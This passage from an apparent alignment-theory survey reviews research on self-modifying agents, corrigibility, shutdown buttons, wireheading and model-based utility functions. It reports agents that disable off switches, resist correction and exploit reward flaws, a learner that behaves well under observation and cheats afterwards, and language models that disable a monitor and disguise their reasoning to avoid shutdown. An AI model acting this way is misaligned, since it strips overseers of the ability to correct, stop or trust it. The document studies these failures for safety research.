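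Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned a version of the argument into a theorem. In his model, a policy $\pi$ looks at the history $h$ and returns two things: an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will choose the next action. Keeping the same policy is one option among many. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $u$ is the agent's present utility function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $v(\pi', ha')$ averages over the observations that might follow the action. The agent, $\pi^{*}$, always returns the pair with the highest value. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that after every possible history $\pi^{*}$ picks itself again. The proof is by contradiction:

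1. Suppose that after some history the agent does strictly better by installing another policy $\pi'$ than by keeping $\pi^{*}$, whatever action it takes along with $\pi^{*}$.
2. Then $\pi'$ also does better than $\pi^{*}$ after the same action, so there is at least one observation after which $\pi'$ has the higher value.
3. But at that point $\pi^{*}$ would itself choose the best available pair of action and next policy, so no other policy can have a higher value there.

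Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He justifies the last assumption by noting that self-modification takes effort. The proposition covers changes to the utility function and to the discount factor. The agent can still improve its predictions. Hibbard explains that it can't judge a better prediction model by looking ahead with its old one, so it has to compare the models against its past observations, and his framework already includes that kind of learning.

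The assumption about strict improvement breaks every tie in favour of staying the same, so the proposition shows only that one optimal policy never modifies itself. Other optimal policies might. Everitt and colleagues (2016) point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of agents that don't know what self-modification would do to them. For safety, they wanted a theorem about every optimal policy.

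They get one by separating two value functions. As in the hedonistic agent's model, every action $a$ has a part that affects the world and a part that changes the agent, which here means choosing the next policy. A new utility function counts as a special case, because it matters only through the policy it leads to. Both value functions score a history $h'$ with the present utility function, $u_t$:

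$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t(h\,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\,\pi}_t(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h\,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\text{re},\,\pi_{\text{next}}}_t(h')\big]$$

The "ignorant" value function evaluates an action as if the current policy $\pi$ will continue to choose the agent's actions. The "realistic" one uses $\pi_{\text{next}}$, the policy that the action has just installed. "Ignorant" and "realistic" are earlier names for the TI-ignoring and TI-considering planners, respectively.

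The theorem about realistic agents starts from a first policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal by the realistic value function. The agent may then rewrite itself as often as it likes. After $t$ steps it has some policy $\pi_t$ and some history $h$, and the theorem states that

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q^{\text{re}}_1(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

The agent's current action is therefore exactly as good, by the first utility function, as the one its original policy would have taken. To prove this, suppose the policy at time $t$ acts optimally by the first utility function. Installing a successor that would act badly after some observation would lower the value of the policy's current action, because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability. An optimal policy therefore never installs such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to each successor in turn. The agent can still rewrite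 its code to run faster or make pointless changes, but none of these changes makes its behaviour worse by the first utility function.

This holds only on the path the agent actually takes. A successor policy may be terrible after histories that the agent's choices never lead to. Everitt and colleagues argue that this should never affect what the agent does. That seems right as long as the body carries out the actions the program chooses. A motor fault that replaced one action with another could put the agent in one of those histories, and the theorem gives no guarantee about what would follow.

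An ignorant agent, by contrast, is indifferent between keeping its program and swapping it for one that acts at random. Changing only the successor that a policy installs at one step leaves the policy's ignorant value the same, because the calculation doesn't include the successor. Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as self-modification, giving the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would foresee the collision and perhaps even the broken circuits, but it would plan the rest of its mission as if the old program were still running. If the shortest route led into the rock, the rover would take it as long as the old program, if still running, could finish the mission.

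In 2016 Everitt and colleagues presented ignorance mostly as a design fault, typical of agents designed as if they stood outside their environment. But they added that an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could still optimize the ignorant value function. By 2021 they treated that combination as a design option with an advantage. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals lets a user correct it, although the same indifference can let a rover wreck itself.

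### Planners that are only nearly optimal

The theorem about realistic agents requires perfect optimization, which no real planner achieves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that a nearly perfect planner might not keep its goal, even approximately.

They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best achievable value by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the agent can modify itself, then by step $t$ the expected value it can have lost from that point onwards may be as large as

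$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

The reason is that discounting reduces a loss of size $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent decides at the first step. The agent tolerates discounted losses up to $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, which grows with $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can earn is 10. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the bound on $\delta$ reaches 10 at step 67, by which time the agent may have turned itself into one that earns nothing.

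Other imperfections do much less harm. Tětek and colleagues also study perfect optimizers with slightly wrong knowledge. With the same discount factor, the loss is at most 0.2 if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, and at most about 1.65 if the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01. Neither bound grows with time. Such an agent always takes the action it judges best and won't rewrite itself in a way it judges worse, so its errors stay the same. This is also true of an agent that discounts the future too steeply.

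These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human can intervene, and they do not claim that every slightly careless agent would decay. Someone who really cared less about later utility could also accept this decay, because the loss measured from the start never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But designers often include a discount factor only to make planning tractable. In that case, a TI-considering planner protects its reward function less than the 2016 theorem suggests, and least in the distant future.

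### Accidents against corrections

Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two planners to the designer. They think it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

If the TI-considering planner's first reward function is wrong, the planner will resist people who try to correct the function. The 2016 paper lists two more drawbacks of realistic agents. First, some agents learn what to value by updating their utility function. A realistic agent would judge each future update by its current function, so it would have a reason to make itself stop learning. Second, designers make agents try random actions from time to time so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent might stop itself from taking them.

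*Corrigibility* (Soares, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents by default have reason to resist. The paper analyses the seemingly small problem of making an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, and finds that no proposal available at the time met all the requirements. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a closely related "switch problem", in which pressing a button should make an AI change from one utility function to another. A solution must make the AI want to keep the button and the switching mechanism working, without leading it to try to cause or prevent a button press.

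A TI-considering planner fails the first two demands if the second utility function would lead it to act differently, since it would then prefer to have no button. A TI-ignoring planner neither prevents the press nor causes it, provided the private and state-based conditions hold. But it has no incentive to keep the button working. If the cable to the button ran across its path, it would cut the cable to save a step, just as the ignorant rover would drive into the rock. People would have to maintain the correction channel themselves.

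Rewards and penalties are a poor substitute for the right kind of planning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a gridworld in which an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. By default, the agent refuses the request. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent detours to a button that prevents the requests. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests. They could penalize pressing the button, but in a more complex environment they could not list every way of blocking a request.

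Hudson's own remedy lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, then scores each action by its predicted value under refusal, with a small bonus for accepting. The agent has no reason to take a detour to avoid an update, because it can simply refuse, and no reason to refuse, because accepting earns the bonus. Like a TI-ignoring planner, it chooses its actions as if its goal would persist, but only for updates that arrive through designated channels. In one test, Hudson used two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was a designated channel. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually disabled only the non-designated tile, as the designers wanted. Agents trained in other ways, including with bonuses for updates, almost never did.

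The TI-ignoring planner also has some practical drawbacks. It optimizes for a hypothetical future in which its current reward function stays in force. Everitt and colleagues warn that this may constrain how engineers can train it, since the data will come from runs in which the function did change. The planner also doesn't prepare for its reward function to be corrected. A TI-ignoring robot that is currently rewarded for rocks might crush diamonds to clear a path, then learn an hour later that its user wanted diamonds. Some learning designs plan for corrections without influencing them, but they require more computation.

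The TI-ignoring planner looks like the safer default for a system whose reward function is still likely to contain mistakes. If an accident changes its function, people can change it back without resistance from the planner. A TI-considering planner that starts with the wrong function may use all its abilities to prevent the repair. The case for the TI-considering planner is stronger when nobody can reach the system to repair it, as with a distant space probe.

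### Which learning algorithms behave like which planner

Many agents learn by trial and error and never run either of the two algorithms, but their behaviour can still resemble one or the other. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are not always carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides them or a part is broken. This is similar to the problem of a changing reward function, since in both cases the agent's later actions will differ from those its present policy would choose.

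Common learning algorithms aim at the same optimal policy when nothing interferes with the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something does. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the new state. The maximum assumes that the agent's best action will come next, even if a supervisor is certain to block it. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be optimal in a world without interference, provided that it tries every action in every state often enough.

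Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the next action. When someone interferes, the next action can mean either the one the policy chose or the one that was executed. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and show that, like Q-learning, it ignores interference. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so it learns to avoid states where overrides will reduce its reward, but it still chooses its current action as if nobody would override it. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that collect the most reward, so they take every kind of interference into account.

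Whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on the quantity it ends up optimizing. Researchers had earlier guessed that it depended on whether the algorithm was on-policy, meaning that it learns from the actions of its current policy, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores interference.

One experiment gives the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, the agent gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, it gets 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent lands in the setting it did not choose. Two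 other experiments use small gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can step on a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

The table gives the results. The average rewards follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
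| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In the simulation game, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies learned to behave well under observation and cheat afterwards, which earns more than the 1.8 for choosing reality and completing the task honestly in both settings. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable, because the supervisor catches them every time and can see that the reward function has a flaw.

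The last two columns show the conflict between accidents and corrections again, since no algorithm both avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone. Langlois and Everitt offer a partial solution, in which engineers record the action the agent chose instead of the one that was carried out. Q-learning then treats drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. By recording the two kinds of interference differently, engineers could have an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves its off switch alone. This works only when the interference depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it can't cover a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

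The experiments use tiny worlds, and the convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network might match these results less closely. Even in the off-switch gridworld, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability caused by a fixed learning rate.

### A test on language models

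The August 2026 version of Hudson's paper tests whether trained language models act to avoid being shut down. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo received programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the test cases. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it found that they intended to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. When the instructions gave them Hudson's transformed version of the same goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in roughly nine cases out of ten, about as often as before. The models therefore took their own shutdown into account when deciding how to reach a goal, as a TI-considering planner would. But the fall to 1% may partly reflect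 models following a new instruction, and because the goal came from a prompt, the experiment does not show whether a model would defend a goal that it had acquired in training.

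## Defining utility over the modelled world instead of observations

In the ten-step example, TI-considering and TI-ignoring planners would both still tape a picture of a diamond over the camera, because the reward function counts diamonds in the camera image. A designer could instead have the planner compute utility from what its world model implies about the goal area. If the model represents the tape on the lens, the image is no longer evidence of a diamond, so taping up the picture adds no utility.

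### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what four kinds of agent would do if they could falsify their own observations. Every observation from the world passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a small program for the box to run on the next observation. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The agent doesn't know that the box exists and has to discover it by experiment.

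A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Ring and Orseau compare what the agent can expect from using the box with what it can expect from leaving it alone. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward per step that it would earn honestly. Then, per step,

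$$v_{\text{box}} > P \cdot 1, \qquad v_{\text{honest}} < P\,\bar{r} + (1-P)\cdot 1$$

The first bound assumes that the agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there. The second assumes that honest behaviour would earn the maximum in any world without a box. Both assumptions favour honesty, and the box still wins once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

The threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, if honest reward averages 0.8, and about 0.67 if it averages 0.5. A real agent would probably switch earlier, because the bounds strongly favor honesty. If the box does exist, exploration can raise $P$ as close to 1 as necessary, so the argument fails only for an agent that already earns the maximum reward honestly.

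The second agent seeks a goal and counts it as reached when its observations pass a test. Its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, but a string of three observations would pass the test. The agent can have the box produce that string, and by a similar pair of bounds it prefers to do so once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The third agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce perfectly predictable observations.

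Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, resists the box. Its utility is higher the less probable its history was, so it gains from observations that rule out many possible worlds. The box returns only what the agent's own program specifies, so faked observations don't rule out any possibilities for the world behind it. The agent may try the box but won't use it consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They offer all four results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems.

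The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves when they use the box, because they have to replace their observations. The reinforcement learning agent has to falsify only the reward, so it can still see everything else and using the box doesn't make it helpless. Ring and Orseau also studied environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. The optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged, because the box provides full reward for as long as nobody interferes. Such an agent could be hard to stop, like the hedonistic agent that has adopted a constant utility function.

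Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such an agent's utility function is too specialized, since people want agents for many tasks, and that the agent could still do harm in pursuit of its goal. For example, an agent that values only information would have reason to collect people's secrets.

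### Utility from the model's internal states

Hibbard had proposed a different remedy in 2012, starting from how people judge things they can't see. His dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged the dogs, as his mental model represented them, to be reasonably happy. A film about happy dogs would have changed what he saw but not this judgement, because he would have known it was a film.

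An artificial agent can do the same in two steps. First, it infers a model of the environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $q$ ranges over programs that might describe the environment. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in the history, given the agent's actions. $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent picks the program with the highest product of these two probabilities, which is the most probable explanation of what it has seen.

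Suppose the agent has made three observations, 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 would produce them with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair-coin program would produce them with probability 0.125. If the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent adopts it. After a hundred observations of which eighty are 1s, the first program gives the data over two hundred million times the probability that the fair-coin program does, which far outweighs the twofold difference in priors.

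Second, the agent computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

Each $z$ is one possible history of the program's internal states that could explain the observations. The agent usually can't tell which history is correct, so it averages their utilities, weighted by probability. For example, if the utility is 1 when a diamond is in the goal area and 0 otherwise, and the agent is 90% sure that one is there, the expected utility is 0.9.

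The history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. During training, the agent learns that some actions determine what the camera shows. If the history includes taping a picture over the lens, the image of a diamond no longer raises the probability that there is one. In the ten-step example, the taping plan now scores 0 instead of 9, while fetching the diamond still scores 8. A utility function that received only observations could not tell real observations from faked ones. Hibbard therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau, whose reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents use observations alone.

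Hibbard's 2014 book makes explicit that the agent scores possible futures with its current model. The utility function takes two inputs, the history up to now and the longer history the agent is evaluating. The agent infers its model from the first and uses it to score the second, much as current-reward-function optimization applies the settings $\Theta_k$ to every later state. If the agent instead inferred a new model inside each imagined future, it could look for futures in which misleading evidence led it to a model that yields high utility.

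Hibbard's first step keeps only one program. A planner could instead keep every program that fits its history and add up the utilities they imply, weighting a program of length $|q|$ by $2^{-|q|}$. The utility function would then take a program and the agent's actions as input, compute everything that happens in that world, including events no sensor records, and assign it a value. The agent would no longer depend on one program being right, but its designers would need a utility function that could identify diamonds inside any program. Hibbard's version has a milder form of this problem, since designers must describe what they value before the agent has learned its model.

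### A hidden variable in a seven-state cycle

Hibbard tested the idea on two small worlds. The first has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is either true or false, and they change at every step:

- $r$ takes the value that $s$ had one step earlier.
- $v$ takes the value that $r$ had one step earlier.
- $s$ becomes true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true one step earlier, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 it comes out the wrong way round.

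Without these occasional breaks, the three variables would either stay false forever or run through the same seven combinations again and again.

The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a switch that acts as the delusion box by replacing both observations with values the agent chooses. At every step the agent guesses true or false, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches $r$ and 0 if not. The agent's actions don't affect any of the three variables.

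During a training period, before this utility function takes effect, the agent learns the rules of its world. The two visible variables have only four combinations, so they cannot by themselves track a seven-step cycle. The agent can also fake its observations for a few steps and then stop, and it finds that the cycle has usually continued as if uninterrupted. The cycle must therefore depend on something the agent does not observe, and the shortest explanation needs a third variable. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 simple candidates for the rules and starting values, and only the rules above reproduced the cycle. A long run of coincidences could still mislead the agent, so Hibbard claims only that it is very likely to learn the right model.

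Once it has the model, the agent's expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess is right. If it thinks the hidden variable is true with probability 0.7, it guesses true and expects 0.7. If it thinks true and false are equally likely, it expects 0.5 whatever it guesses. It can raise its expected utility only by moving the probability closer to 0 or 1, which requires information about the world.

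Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it leaves the switch on. Under the rules as printed, a watching agent does slightly better than 0.99. The hidden variable is simply what $s$ was one step ago, which the agent saw, so its guess is always right. The accuracy falls to 0.99 if it has looked away for one step. It could carry on guessing from its last good observations, but every break it misses makes some of its later predictions wrong. The rules give the following accuracy for an agent that keeps the switch on:

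| Steps with false observations | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

The agent never gains utility by choosing its own observations, and the longer it stays deluded, the more utility it loses. An agent that maximizes this utility function therefore leaves the switch off.

### A variable in plain view

The agent in the first world cannot fake the variable it cares about, because it never observes that variable. In Hibbard's second example, the agent observes the variable $s$ directly unless it uses the switch. The variable now keeps its value for four steps and then gets a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess at one step matches the value of $s$ at the next.

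An agent watching can be sure of the next value on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the switch on, the agent soon loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5.

If the designers had defined utility over the agent's observations, the agent would get 1 whenever its guess matched its next observation, and it could use the switch to make the observation match.

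| What the guess has to match | Average utility when watching | Average utility when deluded |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The modelled variable $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |

A utility function over observations and one over the modelled world give the same result as long as the agent does not tamper with its observations, so nobody could tell from the agent's score which one it uses. They differ only once the agent can control what it sees.

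Hibbard argues that, in general, an agent with a model-based utility function needs accurate estimates of the world to get high utility, and it needs working sensors to make them. Such an agent gains nothing by faking an observation, and it loses some utility if it stops receiving real ones.

The first effect should carry over to any task in which the utility depends on the world and the model represents the faking. The second depends more on the task. Both of Hibbard's agents get utility for correct guesses, so they lose utility as soon as they lose information. An agent that gets utility for diamonds in the goal area gets it whether or not it knows the diamonds are there. It needs its camera to find the diamonds and push them in, but once the last one is in place and nothing can move it, the agent would lose nothing by covering the lens.

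### When watching stops paying

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He also points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model loses its motive to keep observing, because it can calculate everything that will happen. In the 2014 book, he answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent could predict it perfectly.

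Under this reply, the motive stays above zero but could be very small. If the first example's cycle broke with a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, seventy steps without looking would reduce the agent's accuracy by only 0.00004. The agent would then give up its sensors for almost any small advantage, such as the electricity saved by switching off a camera. It would not be seeking false observations, and its own task would hardly suffer, but people who expected it to notice rare events, such as a fire, would be worse off.

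A more basic worry is that the model may be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that agents with inaccurate models have serious failures much simpler than self-delusion. For example, he might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but that mistake would be an accident. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility, so if its model wrongly implies that some trick fills the goal area with diamonds, the search will tend to find that trick.

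The word "wireheading" in the note's title comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard compares a model-based agent to a person who refuses an addictive drug. The person's model of the world predicts that an addict stops caring about health and family, so he rejects addiction based on his current values. The comparison is helpful, but it describes a change of goals, which the person evaluates as a TI-considering planner would. A closer parallel to the delusion box would be a drug that left people's values alone but made them believe that their families were well. Someone who cared about whether the family was actually well would refuse that drug too, while someone who cared only about believing it would take the drug. Hibbard's 2012 paper dealt with changes of goals separately, in its proposition on self-modification.

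### Utility functions that endorse delusion

A utility function over the state of the world can still depend on what the agent's sensors report, because the sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can bring back the incentive for delusion. They divide every state $s$ into two parts. The delusion function $d_s$ describes how the agent's sensors transform the true reward before the agent receives it, and the inner state $\check{s}$ is everything else. For a chess-playing agent, the position on the board belongs to the inner state, while a sensor that always reports a win belongs to the delusion function.

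An agent that maximizes a utility function $u$ over states gives action $a$ the value

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is its probability of ending up in state $s$. If $u$ depends only on the inner state, all states with the same inner state have the same utility, and the agent can add their probabilities together:

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

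The delusion function no longer appears, so tampering with the sensors can affect the value of an action only by changing something in the inner state. The agent therefore has no incentive to tamper for the sake of a better reading. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked but make them useless to the real world. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a utility agent of this kind would not enter the machine.

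The result fails without the condition on $u$. Everitt and Hutter construct the function

$$u^{\text{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ generates the true reward. This is a legitimate function of the state of the world, but its value is whatever the sensors report. It reaches its maximum in any state where the agent has fixed them at 1. A planner with this function and a perfect world model would understand exactly what it had done to its sensors and would score the result as ideal.

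The same thing can happen in Hibbard's second example. The agent's learned model contains both the variable $s$ and the observation. The designers describe their target as "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent has to match that description to $s$. If it matched the description to the observation, it would use the delusion box and average 1 instead of 0.875. The utility function would still be a function of the model, so computing utility from a model does not by itself prevent this.

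Hibbard partly disagreed, arguing in a private communication that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from functions of the inner state. Everitt and Hutter report this in a footnote and answer that a similar argument against self-delusion seems to work for both. Their argument shows that an agent has no reason to falsify its sensors, while Hibbard's examples also give it a reason to keep them working. His examples still satisfy Everitt and Hutter's condition, because both of his utility functions refer to a variable that the delusion box cannot change.

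A utility function that nearly satisfies the condition leaves only a weak incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that if tampering with the sensors can change the utility of any given inner state by at most $\varepsilon$, the value of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from what it would be if tampering had no such effect. In chess, with a utility of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means the agent would give up at most half a percentage point of its chance of winning to delude itself.

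Everitt and Hutter also suggest that designers could build such functions by valuing every small stretch of the state representation by the same rule and adding up the results. If the sensors take up only a small part of the representation, they can contribute only a little to the total. This assumes that things near each other in the world are also near each other in the representation, and that people care about all places roughly equally, so that a happy person counts the same anywhere. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are realistic.

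The problem is harder for agents that learn their utility function from rewards. The function $u^{\text{RL}}$ agrees with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensors are accurate, so no amount of reward data can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be small enough for the agent to ignore it in practice, but they do not prove this.

### Rewarding the whole history

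Designers can also deal with false observations by giving the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations, as in Dewey's utility function, instead of using the agent's world model. The reward can then depend on how an observation came about.

In principle, such a function can always remove the incentive to tamper, provided that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The designers write a reward function that compares every action in the history with the one the policy would have chosen, and gives reward only if they all match. Tampering with a sensor would depart from the policy, so the agent would stop receiving reward. The policy has to be deterministic because one that sometimes acts at random could produce many different histories, and it would not always be possible to determine from the history whether the agent had followed it.

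In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent sees only the four tiles next to it. One special tile sticks a small picture of a diamond onto the agent's camera, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. A function that counts diamonds in the latest view of the goal area gives the agent an incentive to cover its camera with pictures and then walk to the goal. A history-based function can instead reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right until the diamond is in place, and then stops. The agent then gets no reward for visiting the special tile, however many diamonds it sees afterwards.

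To write this function, the designers must already know the solution, and it would be easier to program the moves directly. People use planners so that they can specify the goal and let the agent find an efficient way to reach it. A less rigid function might accept any route but withhold reward for a list of suspicious actions. The planner would again look for a method missing from the list.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the theoretical agent AIXI from maximizing rewards to maximizing a utility function over complete histories. They cite Hibbard's work among the earlier proposals for such agents. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough.

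Without continuity there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent can press a button once, at any step $t$, for a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits never presses the button and gets 0.

The designers also have to decide how to value a history that ends, because some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 but has a 50% risk of ending the history. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the designers treat the end of the history as death and count only the rewards received before it, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. They might instead treat the end as a gap in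 the agent's knowledge and assume the worst continuation, which here is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

These results establish when an agent has a best policy for a given utility function over histories, but not how to write such a function so that it resists false observations. Hibbard's formula is one way to do so, since $u(h)$ depends only on the history. A belief state, the agent's internal summary of what its history shows about the present state of the world, can't contain more information than that history. So designers could also specify through the history any task they can specify through the agent's beliefs. The practical advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted a long record of actions and sensor readings. A reward function that received only the record would also have to detect that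 the diamond in the camera image was a picture on the lens.

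## What the world model must represent, and what happens when it changes

Hibbard's agents avoid the delusion box because their models contain the variable they value and their utility functions identify it correctly. His worlds are small enough for an agent to learn their exact rules. A planner in a house or a factory must use a model that leaves most things out, encodes the rest in its own way, and changes as training continues. The planner's score may therefore not match what its designers wanted, even if it never tampers with anything.

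### Finding the thing to be valued

How designers can write a model-based utility function depends on what they know about the environment in advance. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model by hand and write the utility function in its terms. If they know nothing about it, they cannot define such a function. Agents for the physical world fall in between. Their designers know that the world contains people, buildings and prices, but the agent has to learn its own model of them. The designers therefore describe what they value, and the agent looks for the part of its model that fits the description, which can include text, images, recordings or tables of numbers. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

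In Hibbard's first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because there is exactly one. In a model without hidden variables, the description would match nothing, and the agent would either fail or keep exploring to try to learn a model that contains a match. In a model with two hidden variables, it would match both. A wrong match is probably more dangerous than a missing one, because an agent that has matched the description to the wrong thing will pursue its goal competently and see no sign of a problem.

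Hibbard leaves the matching to existing research on recognizing people and objects, and expects designers to write descriptions flexible enough for it to succeed. But much of that research is about finding John Smith in a picture, while the agent has to find whatever represents him inside a learned model. If the agent settles for whatever makes the camera show his face, a photograph of him will also count as a match.

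Hibbard also argues that other designs need prior knowledge. Nobody could write a good function of observations for a completely unknown environment, and a reward signal that directs an agent correctly already contains a lot of knowledge. This seems right, but people can supply rewards without knowing how the agent's model is organized.

### Telling the world from the sensors

A planner can discount a picture taped over its lens only if its model represents the picture and the goal area separately. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a model that predicts camera images has to represent both the world and the camera, because the images depend on both. But a model can predict accurately without representing facts that could not affect any future observation.

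One version of the rocks-and-diamonds board has a tile that adds fake diamonds by putting pictures of them on the camera. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, they all fall off. Everitt and colleagues note that keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict observations on this board, since those diamonds may come back into view.

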